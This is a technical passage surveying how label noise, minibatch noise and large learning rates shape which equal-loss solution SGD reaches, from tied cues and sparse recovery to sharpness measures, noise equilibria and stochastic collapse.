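A more general argument covers penalties of any shape, as well as noise that does not act through a penalty at all. It has four premises:

1. Exchanging the two cues in every training example leaves the training set unchanged.
2. Exchanging the weights attached to the cues has the same effect on the model's output as exchanging the cues themselves.
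3. The random procedure that draws the initial weights is as likely to produce any set of weights as the exchanged set.
4. The optimizer and its noise treat the two groups of weights alike, so exchanging the weights before a step has the same effect, on average over the random draws, as exchanging them afterwards.

By the third premise, the initial weights and their exchanged version have the same probability distribution. Under the other premises, each training step preserves this equality, so it holds at the end of training. Exchanging the weights turns a share of p into 1 − p, so final shares of 0.8 and 0.2 are equally likely.

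The average share over many runs is therefore ½. If every run ends at the same share, that share must be ½. Otherwise, runs that favour the first cue are as common as runs that favour the second. So symmetric noise can produce an even split, but it cannot systematically favour one particular cue.

The argument doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs. With equal amplitudes and independent random initial weights, the squared and cubed models both satisfy all four premises, yet shares stay scattered between 0 and 1 in the squared model, while runs with positive weights converge to ½ in the cubed model. The argument also doesn't apply to runs that share one set of initial weights, because a fixed start such as (0.3, 0.1) violates the third premise.

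A consistent preference therefore points to an asymmetry in the set-up. If each cue were equally likely to win, ten independent runs would all favour the same one with probability 1/512. With amplitudes of 2 and 1, the data break the first premise, and label noise converts that difference into a preference for the weaker cue. Real networks usually break the second premise as well. An image classifier processes the shape of an animal and the texture of the grass through different operations, so no simple exchange of weights turns one into the other.

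### Cues that are almost alike

One objection is that real cues are never exactly alike, so exact ties would matter only in theory. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) supports this objection by proving that the lasso has exactly one solution with probability 1 if the feature values come from a continuous probability distribution. In the squared model, too, any difference in amplitude eventually breaks the tie.

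Tibshirani notes that features that take only a few values are an exception. Text data contain many of them. If two words always appear together in a training set, the features that record their presence are identical, so no measurement on that set can distinguish them.

Label noise takes much longer to shift the share when the amplitudes are nearly equal. The share falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in 8,200 steps when the amplitudes are 2 and 1, but takes about 1.1 million steps when they are 1.01 and 1, at the same η and σ. In the second case, a share that starts at 0.5 would fall only to about 0.40 in 100,000 steps. Runs that start with very different shares would still have very different shares at the end, so a near tie can behave like an exact one over a realistic training time.

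A strictly convex penalty selects a solution even when the amplitudes are equal, and small differences in amplitude hardly change the result. In the cubed model, the trace is lowest when the two shares are in the ratio a₂² to a₁². Amplitudes of 1.01 and 1 give the first cue a share of 0.495, and amplitudes of 2 and 1 give it 0.2. In the squared model, even the 1% difference sends the first cue's share to zero if training lasts long enough. Zou and Hastie proved a similar stability result for the elastic net, which adds the sum of squared coefficients to the lasso penalty. If two features have correlation ρ and their coefficients have the same sign, the gap between the coefficients is at most proportional to √(2(1 − ρ)), which shrinks to zero as the features become identical.

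The lasso lacks this stability. Zou and Hastie observe that it tends to keep one feature from a highly correlated group, and that the choice is largely arbitrary. A tiny difference in the sample can then determine which feature it keeps. With long enough training, every seed might lead to the same cue on one dataset and to the other cue on a fresh sample from the same source.

### Recovering a few relevant inputs

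Label noise does much better when the inputs vary independently. Theorems about this case concern sparse recovery, which means finding the few inputs that affect the label among many that do not.

*Shape Matters* analyses the squared model with d independent, normally distributed inputs, of which only r matter. Its argument can be simplified to a single weight v that noise multiplies by 1 + η or 1 − η at each step, with equal probability. The average of v stays the same, but a step up and a step down together multiply v by 1 − η², so its typical value shrinks. With η = 0.1 and a starting value of v = 1, the median after 1,000 steps is about 0.007, while a few very large values keep the average at 1.

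In the full model, the gradient opposes this shrinkage for the relevant inputs only. The proof analyses training in three stages, each with a lower learning rate than the last. At the highest rate, noise outweighs the gradient and shrinks every weight to at most 1/d. At the next rate, the gradient raises the relevant weights to within 0.1 of their true values while noise keeps shrinking the rest. The lowest rate removes most of the remaining error. The method succeeds with probability at least 0.9 from arbitrarily large initial weights, using about r² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

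If all weights start at τ, the theorem requires label errors of order τ²d², again ignoring logarithms. For τ = 1 and d = 1,000 inputs, that means errors of about a million. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues point out that much weaker noise is enough to shrink the weights. They tested recovery with a label-noise variance of 0.001, using 40 examples with 100 inputs, of which four mattered. Gradient descent and SGD both recovered the true coefficients to within about 0.002 with label noise, but not without it. They also proved that too much noise removes the relevant inputs along with the others. In the two-cue model this happens when ησ² exceeds the reciprocal of the weaker amplitude. With η = 0.01 and amplitudes of at least 1, label errors with a standard deviation above 10 are enough.

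Li, Wang and Arora's theorem on differences of squares reduced the number of examples needed. If κ of the d inputs matter, a constant times κ ln d examples are enough. Training needs a small enough constant learning rate η and about 1/η² steps. The chance of drawing a training set for which the result fails falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

They compared this with gradient descent in the kernel regime, where the initial weights are so large that training barely changes them relative to their size. The model then behaves like ordinary linear regression, and gradient descent spreads the prediction over many inputs. With n examples, its expected error is at least 1 − n/d times that of a model that always outputs zero, so it needs Ω(d) examples, or at least a constant fraction of d. For 10,000 inputs of which 100 matter, κ ln d is about 920. With 920 examples, gradient descent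 in this regime would still have at least about 91% of the error of always outputting zero. This comparison ignores the unstated constant in the upper bound, so the advantage of label noise could be smaller.

Some evidence suggests that label noise leads ordinary networks to sparser solutions. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, randomly flipping labels during training raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by around 1.5%. These networks also kept higher accuracy than those trained without flipped labels after the researchers deleted the same proportion of weights from each. But a network with fewer important weights doesn't necessarily use fewer cues, since a few weights can combine several cues.

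### Why a unique optimum erases the starting point

In the model of Li, Wang and Arora, the perfect fits form a flat set when described by their coefficients, and on that set the penalty from label noise is a weighted sum of absolute coefficients. This penalty has no local minima above its lowest value, so the drift can move downhill from any solution with a higher penalty. With enough independent inputs, only one set of coefficients minimises it. The drift could still stall where some weights are zero, as it would at p = 1 in the two-cue model, but Li, Wang and Arora proved that a run that starts with no zero weights cannot end at such a point unless it is the optimum. All these runs therefore reach the same function. The initial weights affect only the signs of the final ones, which squaring removes.

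*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves a comparable result for a class of two-layer networks. In the limit of small steps, label noise moves the network exponentially fast to a global minimum of the trace, where all the neurons are copies of a single vector. The theorem assumes that the neurons start in the span of the training inputs. When two cues always move together, that span is a line, so the assumption fixes each neuron's relative weights on the cues before any noise acts.

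The solution is no longer unique when two cues are duplicates. If two features have identical values in every example, moving some of the coefficient from one to the other changes neither the fit nor the penalty. Tibshirani proved that the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. Here the solutions form a segment, and the drift favours no point on it over another. If the relevant input in a sparse-recovery problem has an exact copy, label noise can still remove the irrelevant inputs and bring the pair's combined coefficient to the right value. In the squared model, however, every step multiplies the pair's two weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays where the random initialization set it.

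## How the shape of the noise and the parametrization change the choice

The two-cue models have a single output, so their label noise can vary only in strength. In a network with several outputs, some outputs may have noisier labels than others, and this difference changes which equal-loss solution SGD reaches. The parametrization also affects the choice here, as it did for squared and cubed weights.

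### The entropic loss

The entropic loss is an approximate rule for predicting these effects. It adds a penalty on the size of the minibatch gradient g to the ordinary loss:

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) E‖g‖²,

where E denotes the average over random batches. The name comes from Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, who compare the penalty to the forces that random motion produces in physical systems.

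The penalty corrects for the finite size of each step. A single step of size η on a batch moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the batch loss. Many tiny steps of the same total size on that batch would end near θ − ηg + ½η²Hg, where H is the Hessian of the batch loss, because the gradient changes along the way. Adding (η/4)‖g‖² to the loss adds ½ηHg to its gradient, which cancels the difference, so tiny steps on the modified loss closely follow the real steps. The entropic loss is the average of this modified loss over batches.

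E‖g‖² equals ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the minibatch gradient, and this variance is proportional to 1/B for batches of B independent examples. Since ∇L is zero on the minimizer manifold, the entropic loss ranks solutions there by how much their gradients vary between batches. It does not rank solutions for full-batch gradient descent, or for SGD on a network that fits every fixed label exactly.

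With one output and independent label errors of variance σ², the penalty at a solution is ησ²/(4B) times the Hessian trace. This matches Damian and colleagues' result for small step sizes.

Some evidence also comes from an ordinary network. When Ziyin, Xu and Chuang lowered the learning rate of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at epoch 100, the network's gradients grew. The entropic loss predicts this because a smaller learning rate weakens the penalty on large gradients.

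The rule fails for some kinds of noise. Isotropic noise added to the gradient has the same average size everywhere on the valley floor, so the entropic loss has the same value at every position there. But the direct calculation for that valley showed that the noise pushes the weights toward lower curvature. The entropic loss misses this effect because it depends only on the size of the noise, not on how far the noise moves the weights before the loss pulls them back.

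### Learning the identity from noisy labels

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, tested the entropic loss on a network that only has to reproduce its input. Each label is the input plus a random error. The network has two linear residual layers, which add a matrix multiple of their input to the input itself, so its output is

(I + W₂)(I + W₁)x.

The loss is lowest whenever M₂M₁ = I, where M₁ = I + W₁ and M₂ = I + W₂. This holds when W₁ and W₂ are both zero, and also when M₁ is any other invertible matrix and M₂ is its inverse. The experiment therefore shows how noise selects among different weights that compute the same function.

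If the input is a single number, the solutions form the hyperbola m₁m₂ = 1, as in the u·v·x model. The entropic penalty is proportional to m₁² + m₂², which on this curve is lowest where both weights are 1 or both are −1. In four example runs, the weights quickly reached the curve and then drifted to one of these points. The initial weights determined which point they reached, because the hyperbola's two branches are separate.

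With more dimensions, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the label errors, scaled so that their average variance is 1. On the manifold, the penalty is proportional to

tr G + tr(ΣG⁻¹), where G = M₁ᵀM₁.

A large first layer sends large signals to the second, which makes the second layer's gradient noisier. But a small first layer requires a large second layer, which amplifies the label errors as they pass back to the first. The best compromise between these two effects is G² = Σ. The singular values of M₁, which measure how much it stretches the input along perpendicular directions, are then the fourth roots of the noise variances. For example, a direction with 16 times the noise variance of another has twice the singular value.

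If the noise is isotropic, every singular value is 1 and M₁ is orthogonal, so the first layer rotates or reflects the input and the second reverses this. Arditi and colleagues trained networks with 16-dimensional inputs from 16 seeds, and after two million steps the layers were close to orthogonal in every run. With anisotropic noise, the singular values closely followed the fourth-root rule, and their standard deviation across five runs was smaller than the plotted markers. In networks with three to five layers, trained from six seeds at each depth, only the first and last layers showed the unevenness of the noise, as predicted.

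The penalty leaves part of the solution undetermined. For any orthogonal matrix U, replacing M₁ with UM₁ and M₂ with M₂Uᵀ changes neither the function nor G. The noise therefore determines how much the first layer stretches the input but not how it rotates the result. In the isotropic experiments, the final rotation depended on the initial weights, so runs ended with the same singular values but different internal representations.

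Weight decay can remove this freedom. With isotropic noise, it brought the layers close to the identity, although some runs from large initial weights approached a reflection instead. With anisotropic noise, each singular value settles between 1 and the fourth root of its noise variance, and the weights do not reach zero at any finite strength of weight decay.

### The same functions with different weights

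Arditi and colleagues then wrote each weight matrix as a product, W = PQ, where P and Q are square matrices that training adjusts separately. This doesn't change which functions the network can represent, but it changes the gradients. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor. If both are zero, the label errors produce no gradient noise, so zero weights are the only solution on the manifold with no entropic penalty.

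The experiments showed the predicted collapse. The table gives the combined size of what the two layers add to their inputs, relative to the size of the network's input. Each value is an average over six runs of 800,000 steps without weight decay.

| Weights | Units | Isotropic noise | Anisotropic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Linear | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| Direct | ReLU | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Factored | Linear | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
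| Factored | ReLU | 0.0028 | 0.0030 |

In all eight cases, the average error in reproducing the input was below 1% of the input's size. Factoring the weights therefore had a large effect on the solution that would be hard to see from the error alone. The finding also held for nonlinear ReLU networks, which the derivation does not cover.

The predictions were less accurate when the inputs also varied unevenly, in directions at 45 degrees to those of the label noise. The gap remained at smaller learning rates, and Arditi and colleagues do not explain it. One possible reason is the limitation seen in the valley, since the fluctuations around the manifold depend on the curvature as well as the noise. All these experiments used small models, fresh examples at every step and a constant learning rate, without momentum or Adam.

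### Uneven label noise can select sharper solutions

The identity task also shows that SGD can move away from flat solutions. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) solved the general case of a deep linear network that learns any linear function from noisy labels. Assuming that SGD minimizes the gradient fluctuation over the minimizer manifold, they found that the resulting solutions all have the same Hessian eigenvalues. The Hessian's trace is the lowest possible only when the label noise is isotropic.

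The trace counts every output's sensitivity to the weights equally, but the gradient fluctuation multiplies each output's sensitivity by that output's noise variance. Making a noisy output less sensitive can therefore lower the fluctuation even if a less noisy output becomes much more sensitive.

For example, suppose a two-layer linear network learns the identity on two inputs, and the label errors have a standard deviation of 10 on one output and 1 on the other. Xu and colleagues' formula gives a Hessian trace of about 18.7 at the selected solution, compared with 8 at the flattest solution. Making the noise more uneven can raise the selected trace without limit.

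In experiments with multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks and Transformers, more uneven label noise also led to a higher trace. When the researchers switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent during training, the trace stopped rising, which supports their claim that the noise caused the rise. They suggest that a similar effect may occur in language models because some words are much easier to predict than others, but the linear model does not establish this.

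These results are consistent with the earlier theorems about label noise and the trace, because a single output has only one noise variance, but they limit how far those theorems extend to networks with many outputs. The solvable model includes only the leading effect of the learning rate, so it does not describe training at the edge of stability.

### When the starting point stops mattering

In some networks, multiplying one group of weights u by a constant and dividing another group w by it leaves the loss on every example unchanged. The incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU unit have this rescaling symmetry. For such weights, gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise keeps ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² at its initial value throughout training.

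Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a "law of balance" for how minibatch noise changes this difference:

d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = −(η/B)(uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w),

where t is the number of steps times η, and the matrices C₁ and C₂ describe the gradient noise. The equation has no random term because the random kicks to the two squared norms cancel. When u and w are single numbers, |u² − w²| shrinks toward zero as long as the noise persists. This is the balancing already worked out for the u·v·x model, but the law applies to any differentiable loss with the same symmetry. When u and w contain several weights, the gradient noise in the two groups becomes equal, but their norms need not.

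In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to a broader class of symmetries. They proved that each line of equivalent weights contains one point, which they called a noise equilibrium, where the noise-driven movement stops. In a matrix-factorization experiment, SGD reached the predicted equilibrium, while gradient descent from the same initial weights ended more than an order of magnitude away. They concluded that SGD converges to solutions that do not depend on the initial weights.

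That conclusion holds only under certain conditions:

- The symmetry must stretch or shrink the weights. Pure rotations do not qualify, which is why the orthogonal matrix U stayed undetermined in the identity task.
- The equilibrium is unique only along one line of equivalent weights. Runs that reach different lines can end differently.
- The noise must persist. It vanishes when a network fits every fixed label, unless weight decay supplies another force. Ziyin, Li and colleagues consider such solutions irrelevant to large language models, which overlooks fine-tuning on small datasets.
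- The equilibrium must be at a finite distance. If normalization makes a layer's output independent of the scale of its weights, noise makes those weights grow indefinitely without weight decay.
- Training must last long enough, because the speed of this movement is proportional to η/B.

The first condition explains what happened to tied cues in the squared model. With equal amplitudes, the solutions form a circle, so changing the share only rotates the pair of weights. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang proved that any continuous symmetry that remains in the entropic loss must preserve the norm of the weights, as this rotation does. They also proved that the entropic loss keeps norm-preserving discrete symmetries, such as exchanging the two weights, in line with the earlier symmetry argument. They note that using a separate step size for each weight, as Adam does, can also break rotation symmetries.

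Ziyin, Li and Ueda found the same dependence on initial weights in a model that adds up several products of weights, each multiplied by the same input. Two tied cues with equal amplitudes are a special case because they carry identical signals during training. If each product contains two weights, the ratio between any two nonzero products eventually stays constant. Noise can balance the weights inside each product without determining which product contributes more. With three or more weights per product, the nonzero products become equal in size. These results agree with those for squared and cubed weights, although here the noise comes from examples the model cannot fit exactly. A product whose weights all start at zero stays at zero, however many weights it contains.

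### Is flatness a property of the function?

A long-standing objection to explanations based on flatness is that the Hessian depends on the weights as well as on the function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made this point in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) using the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by it leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the trace and the sharpness arbitrarily large. In the u·v·x model, for example, the trace rises toward both ends of the hyperbola, although every point on the curve gives the same function and so performs equally well on new data.

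The law of balance partly resolves this problem, because SGD with persistent noise moves away from most of the rescaled solutions. Comparing trained networks is therefore different from comparing arbitrary rescaled copies. But the balanced solution may not have the lowest trace when the label noise is uneven, and a network may stop training before it reaches balance.

Another reply is to measure curvature in a way that rescaling cannot change. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) propose tr(G⁻¹H), where G is now the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Changing the parametrization transforms G and H in ways that cancel. In experiments with small networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they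 report that this measure tracked test performance more reliably than the trace of H.

However, their theory assumes that G is invertible, which is false on a minimizer manifold with a rescaling symmetry because moving along the symmetry changes no prediction. For squared error, leaving out the directions with zero response does not solve the problem. G and H are proportional on the remaining directions at an interpolating solution, so the measure depends only on the number of curved directions and cannot rank solutions on a manifold where that number is constant. Ahmed and colleagues avoided the inversion problem in their experiments by adding a small constant to a diagonal estimate of G, but they acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant.

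Invariant sharpness measures also don't necessarily predict performance. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested measures that adjust for the scale of the weights, on image and language models. These measures correlated poorly with generalization and more closely with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper solutions had lower error on data that differed from the training distribution. This is particularly relevant to tied cues, which can be distinguished only by testing on such data.

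In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and found settings in which flatness guarantees generalization and others in which some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. In some of these last settings, algorithms that minimize sharpness also generalized badly. In others they still generalized well, so something besides flatness must have determined which solution they reached.

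### What a lower trace reveals about cues

The trace can fall without the network changing which cue it uses. Suppose each cue has amplitude 1 and its coefficient is a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. The trace at a solution is u₁² + v₁² + u₂² + v₂². Label noise makes the two weights in each product equal in size, which lowers the trace to 2 if both coefficients are positive. That minimum is the same for every share between 0 and 1, so the initial weights still determine how much the network relies on each cue.

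Even when the trace does depend on the share, its preferred cue can be a consequence of the parametrization. In the squared model with equal amplitudes of 1, insert fixed positive constants c₁ and c₂ into the output:

c₁u₁²x₁ + c₂u₂²x₂.

The weights can compensate for any choice of constants, so the model can represent the same functions as before. But the share of the first cue is now p = c₁u₁², and the trace is

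4[c₁p + c₂(1 − p)].

The flattest solution uses only the second cue when the constants are 2 and 1, and only the first when they are 1 and 2, although the training data and the available functions are the same. Predicting which cue a network will use therefore requires knowing how the weights produce each cue's contribution, as well as knowing that training prefers flatter solutions. For networks with several outputs, it also requires knowing how the label noise is distributed among the outputs.

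## Minibatch noise and large steps without label noise

Label noise keeps changing the weights after a network has fitted its training data, but ordinary minibatch noise does not. Once the network fits every label, the gradient of every batch is zero, so SGD stops changing the weights. Minibatch noise can therefore affect which solution SGD finds only before this point, or in training that never reaches it.

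### Starting from a bad solution

This is why Damian and colleagues needed label noise to improve their two poor CIFAR-10 networks. Minibatch SGD would have stayed at either one.

SGD can also stay close to a bad starting point that does not yet fit the labels. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained networks on randomly labelled images and then switched to the correct labels. The errors were large after the switch, so minibatch noise was present. A ResNet18 still ended up near its starting point. Its weights moved by about 21% of their final size during the second stage, compared with 95% for a network started from ordinary random weights. Both networks fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images, but their test accuracies differed by almost 29 percentage points. The table gives averages over five seeds.

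| Training method | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight decay and data augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization contributes far more to the success of large networks than researchers had understood. Their momentum result complicates this conclusion, because momentum adds no penalty to the loss. At the setting they used, momentum makes the effective learning rate about ten times larger, so larger steps may explain part of the improvement. They used standard learning-rate schedules and note that an unusually large rate might also let plain SGD escape.

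### Solutions that SGD cannot stay near

SGD does not move from an exact solution, but a small disturbance brings the noise back. If the noise then increases the loss faster than the gradient reduces it, SGD moves away. A solution is linearly stable if SGD stays nearby after a small disturbance when the network's outputs are approximated as linear in the weights.

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, used this idea to limit how sharp a solution SGD can settle at. Let Σ/B be the covariance of the minibatch noise for batches of size B, and let H be the Hessian at the solution. The noise in one step adds (η²/2B) tr(HΣ) to the expected loss. Wu and colleagues compare Σ with H through the alignment factor

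μ = tr(HΣ) / (2L‖H‖²),

where L is the current loss and ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The factor is 1 if the noise covariance equals 2L times the Hessian. Substituting it into the previous expression shows that each step multiplies the expected loss by at least η²μ‖H‖²/B. If μ is always at least μ₀, a stable solution must satisfy

‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀).

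SGD moves exponentially fast away from a solution that breaks this condition. The limit does not depend on the number of weights or examples, provided that μ₀ does not. Wu and colleagues proved that the factor is at least 1 for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. In a convolutional network, they found that it fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold.

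For example, with η = 0.1, B = 1 and μ₀ = 1, the limit on the Frobenius norm is 10. A solution with four eigenvalues of 6 has a Frobenius norm of 12, so SGD cannot stay there. Full-batch gradient descent can, because each eigenvalue is below 2/η = 20. At a batch size of 4, the SGD limit rises to 20 and no longer rules out this solution.

This condition rules out some solutions but doesn't rank the rest, so runs with different seeds can end at any of the remaining ones. It also doesn't favor one equal cue over another in the squared model, because the Hessian there has the same single nonzero eigenvalue at every share.

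### What noise does before the fit

Noise can affect which solution training reaches even if it vanishes at that solution. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied a weighted sum of inputs in which each coefficient is a difference of squares, w₊² − w₋². Both w₊ and w₋ start at the same positive value α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

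Suppose that SGD picks an example with input x and error r, the output minus the label. With their scaling of the loss, one step multiplies w₊ by 1 − ηrx and w₋ by 1 + ηrx. The product w₊w₋ is therefore multiplied by

1 − η²r²x².

The product shrinks at every step with a nonzero error, whatever the error's sign. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, it would stay at α². Ordinary full-batch steps also shrink it, but usually by less, because they average rx over the examples before squaring, so positive and negative values partly cancel.

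The size of this product matters because α controls which solution gradient descent finds. Small initial weights lead to a solution with a low sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to be sparse. Large ones lead to a low sum of squared coefficients, which spreads the prediction over many inputs. Pesme and colleagues proved that SGD reaches the solution that gradient descent would reach from smaller initial weights,

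α∞ = α exp(−2ηh ∫L dt),

where h is the average square of the input in question, t is the number of steps times η, and the integral covers the whole of training. A loss that falls more slowly leaves more time for shrinkage and gives a sparser result.

The proof covers a continuous-time model of SGD, and its result holds with high probability when the learning rate is small enough. The researchers tested the result on 40 examples with 100 inputs each, only five of which affected the output. SGD recovered the true coefficients better than gradient descent from the same starting values. They then calculated α∞ from the SGD run and started gradient descent from it, and gradient descent reached nearly the same solution as SGD.

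The effective starting value α∞ depends on the random path of the loss, so two SGD runs from identical initial weights ended with different errors on new data. Both did better than gradient descent. Noise thus made the solution sparser in every run, but by different amounts. These differences matter less as α∞ becomes smaller, because all runs then approach the solution with the lowest sum of absolute coefficients. Tibshirani's result implies that this solution is unique when the inputs are drawn from a continuous distribution.

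If two inputs are exact copies, minibatch noise cannot change each copy's share of the prediction, for the same reason that label noise cannot in the squared model. The shares are equal if all weights start at the same α. Otherwise, the initial weights determine them.

When the copies have different amplitudes, the shrinkage favours the weaker one, as label noise does, but it may not last long enough to matter. In the two-cue squared model with amplitudes of 2 and 1, initial weights of 0.01 and η = 0.01, reducing the stronger cue's share to one half requires lowering ln u₁ − 2 ln u₂ by 4.6. Each step lowers it by about 4η²r². Without label noise, r approaches zero within a few hundred steps, so the total reduction is only about 0.04 and the stronger cue still supplies about 99% of the prediction.

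García Malaxechebarría and colleagues study diagonal linear networks with d inputs, trained on a fresh example at every step, at learning rates too large for most continuous-time models. The earlier result that runs follow nearly the same loss and curvature has an explicit rate. For any ε below ½, they differ from a fixed curve by at most a constant times d^(−ε), with probability approaching 1 as d grows. In the simulations, larger learning rates could make the loss rise sharply while the curvature fell.

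They also proved that a closely matching continuous-time process brings the loss on new data to zero exponentially fast, with high probability, when all weights start at 1 and the learning rate is below a fixed constant. But the analysis assumes uncorrelated Gaussian inputs. If all of these inputs vary, only one set of coefficients gives zero loss, so there are no tied cues for the noise to select between.

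### Large steps that keep the loss from settling

A common training schedule keeps the learning rate high for many epochs and then lowers it. The training loss often falls quickly, then plateaus well above zero until the learning rate drops. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) calls this loss stabilization. The network keeps changing during this phase, and a longer phase usually leads to better test accuracy. In one set of ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, the final test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the learning rate and its schedule.

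Andriushchenko and colleagues explain this by treating minibatch noise as a form of label noise. They proved that one SGD step on a single example equals a full-batch step with altered labels. The altered labels make each unselected example appear perfectly fitted and multiply the selected example's error by n, the number of examples. The label changes average to zero over the random choice of example, and their variance is proportional to the training loss, so the label noise stays high if the loss does.

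They also proved that large steps can keep the loss from ever approaching zero in a model with one weight θ and output xθ². If the inputs lie between a and b, the labels are generated with θ = 1, and the weight starts between 0 and 1, then learning rates between 1/a² and 1.25/b² keep the loss between two positive constants. The weight eventually crosses the solution at every step. Such learning rates exist only if b is less than about 1.12a, so the inputs must be very similar in size.

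The rest of the explanation is a conjecture that, while the loss is stable, SGD behaves like gradient descent with label noise of constant strength, and that this noise shrinks the columns of the Jacobian, each of which corresponds to one weight. Columns that the network does not need to fit the data could shrink to zero. In diagonal linear networks, this matches the sparse recovery that Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues had already proved for label noise. For deeper networks, the evidence is experimental.

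The researchers measured the rank of the Jacobian in small networks, counting only singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest. In deep networks the matrix was too large, so they used a feature sparsity coefficient. This is the average percentage of a layer's units that are active on an input, counting each group of units whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 as one unit. A lower coefficient means fewer distinct active features.

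They used no weight decay in these experiments:

- In a diagonal linear network with 80 examples and 200 inputs, of which 20 mattered, the training loss levelled off near 0.03. Runs that kept a large learning rate for 10%, 30% or 50% of training had progressively lower test loss, and during this phase both the rank and the number of nonzero coefficients fell.
- In the 12-point curve-fitting task of Blanc and colleagues, a network of 100 ReLU units learned a simpler curve when the learning rate rose for 50% of training before falling, rather than for 2%. Still larger rates prevented it from fitting all the points.
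- A three-layer network with 10 units in each hidden layer learned from 50 examples produced by a network with only two units per hidden layer. All schedules ended with a training loss of 0.001, but longer periods at a large learning rate gave lower test loss, a lower rank and fewer distinct active features.
- In DenseNet-100, a deep image classifier, the coefficient near the output was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with larger ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, the test error in the basic set-up was 60% with a small learning rate and 35% with a large one.

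For some of these networks, no constant learning rate produced a stable loss, and the researchers had to increase the rate gradually at the start. Neither minibatch noise nor large steps were enough alone in the diagonal network, where small-step SGD did not find the sparse solution and full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not in general find the sparsest one. For natural images, Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error.

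The measurements support the claim that networks consistently tend toward sparse features, but not that they choose the same ones. Two networks can both have a coefficient of 15% and respond to different parts of an image. In the squared model, a high loss would not change the shares of equal cues. If the cues had unequal amplitudes, the persistent error would keep moving the prediction toward the weaker one, as label noise does.

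### Neurons that vanish or become copies

Sparse networks can also arise because noise removes neurons or makes them identical. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studied regions that SGD cannot leave once it enters them, called invariant sets. One set contains the networks in which a particular neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If the neuron's activation function outputs zero for a zero input, as most common ones do, the gradients for all these parameters are also zero. Another set contains the networks in which two neurons in a layer have identical weights, so the two neurons receive identical gradients and stay identical.

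Training rarely starts in an invariant set, but noise can draw the weights toward one. Consider a single weight θ near zero, and suppose that both the gradient and the noise are proportional to θ. The loss pushes θ away from zero at a relative rate μ, which here is a growth rate rather than the alignment factor, while noise multiplies it by random factors with variance ζ² per unit of time. As in the single-weight argument from *Shape Matters*, random factors that average 1 still shrink the typical weight. Its logarithm changes at the average rate

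μ − ζ²/2,

and the weight collapses to zero if ζ² exceeds 2μ. SGD can therefore approach a point where the training loss has a local maximum. For minibatch noise, ζ² is proportional to η/B, so larger learning rates favour collapse. The condition is exact for one weight in a continuous-time model. With many weights, Chen and colleagues proved only that a similar condition is sufficient.

The loss ¼(θ² − μ)² illustrates the threshold. It has minima at √μ and −√μ and a local maximum between them. If the noise is weak, each run stays near the minimum on the side where it started, because the noise disappears at θ = 0 and the weight never crosses that point. Once ζ² reaches 2μ, the weight goes to zero in every run. In this example, strong noise removes the influence of the starting point only because the model stops fitting the data.

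In a larger network, collapse can remove some directions and leave others. Chen and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network trained on noisy examples generated by a simpler linear network. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent directions, each with a strength s. The network's response in a direction grows only if s exceeds ηζ²/2, where ζ now measures the strength of the gradient noise.

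Suppose ηζ² = 1, so directions weaker than 0.5 collapse. In a direction with s = 0.3, the logarithm of the response typically falls by 0.4 per unit of time. If the learning rate then drops by a factor of 10, the logarithm rises by 0.5 per unit instead. Time is steps times the learning rate, so the response needs eight times as many steps to recover as it took to shrink. A long period at a high learning rate can therefore keep weak, noisy directions out of the final network even after the rate falls.

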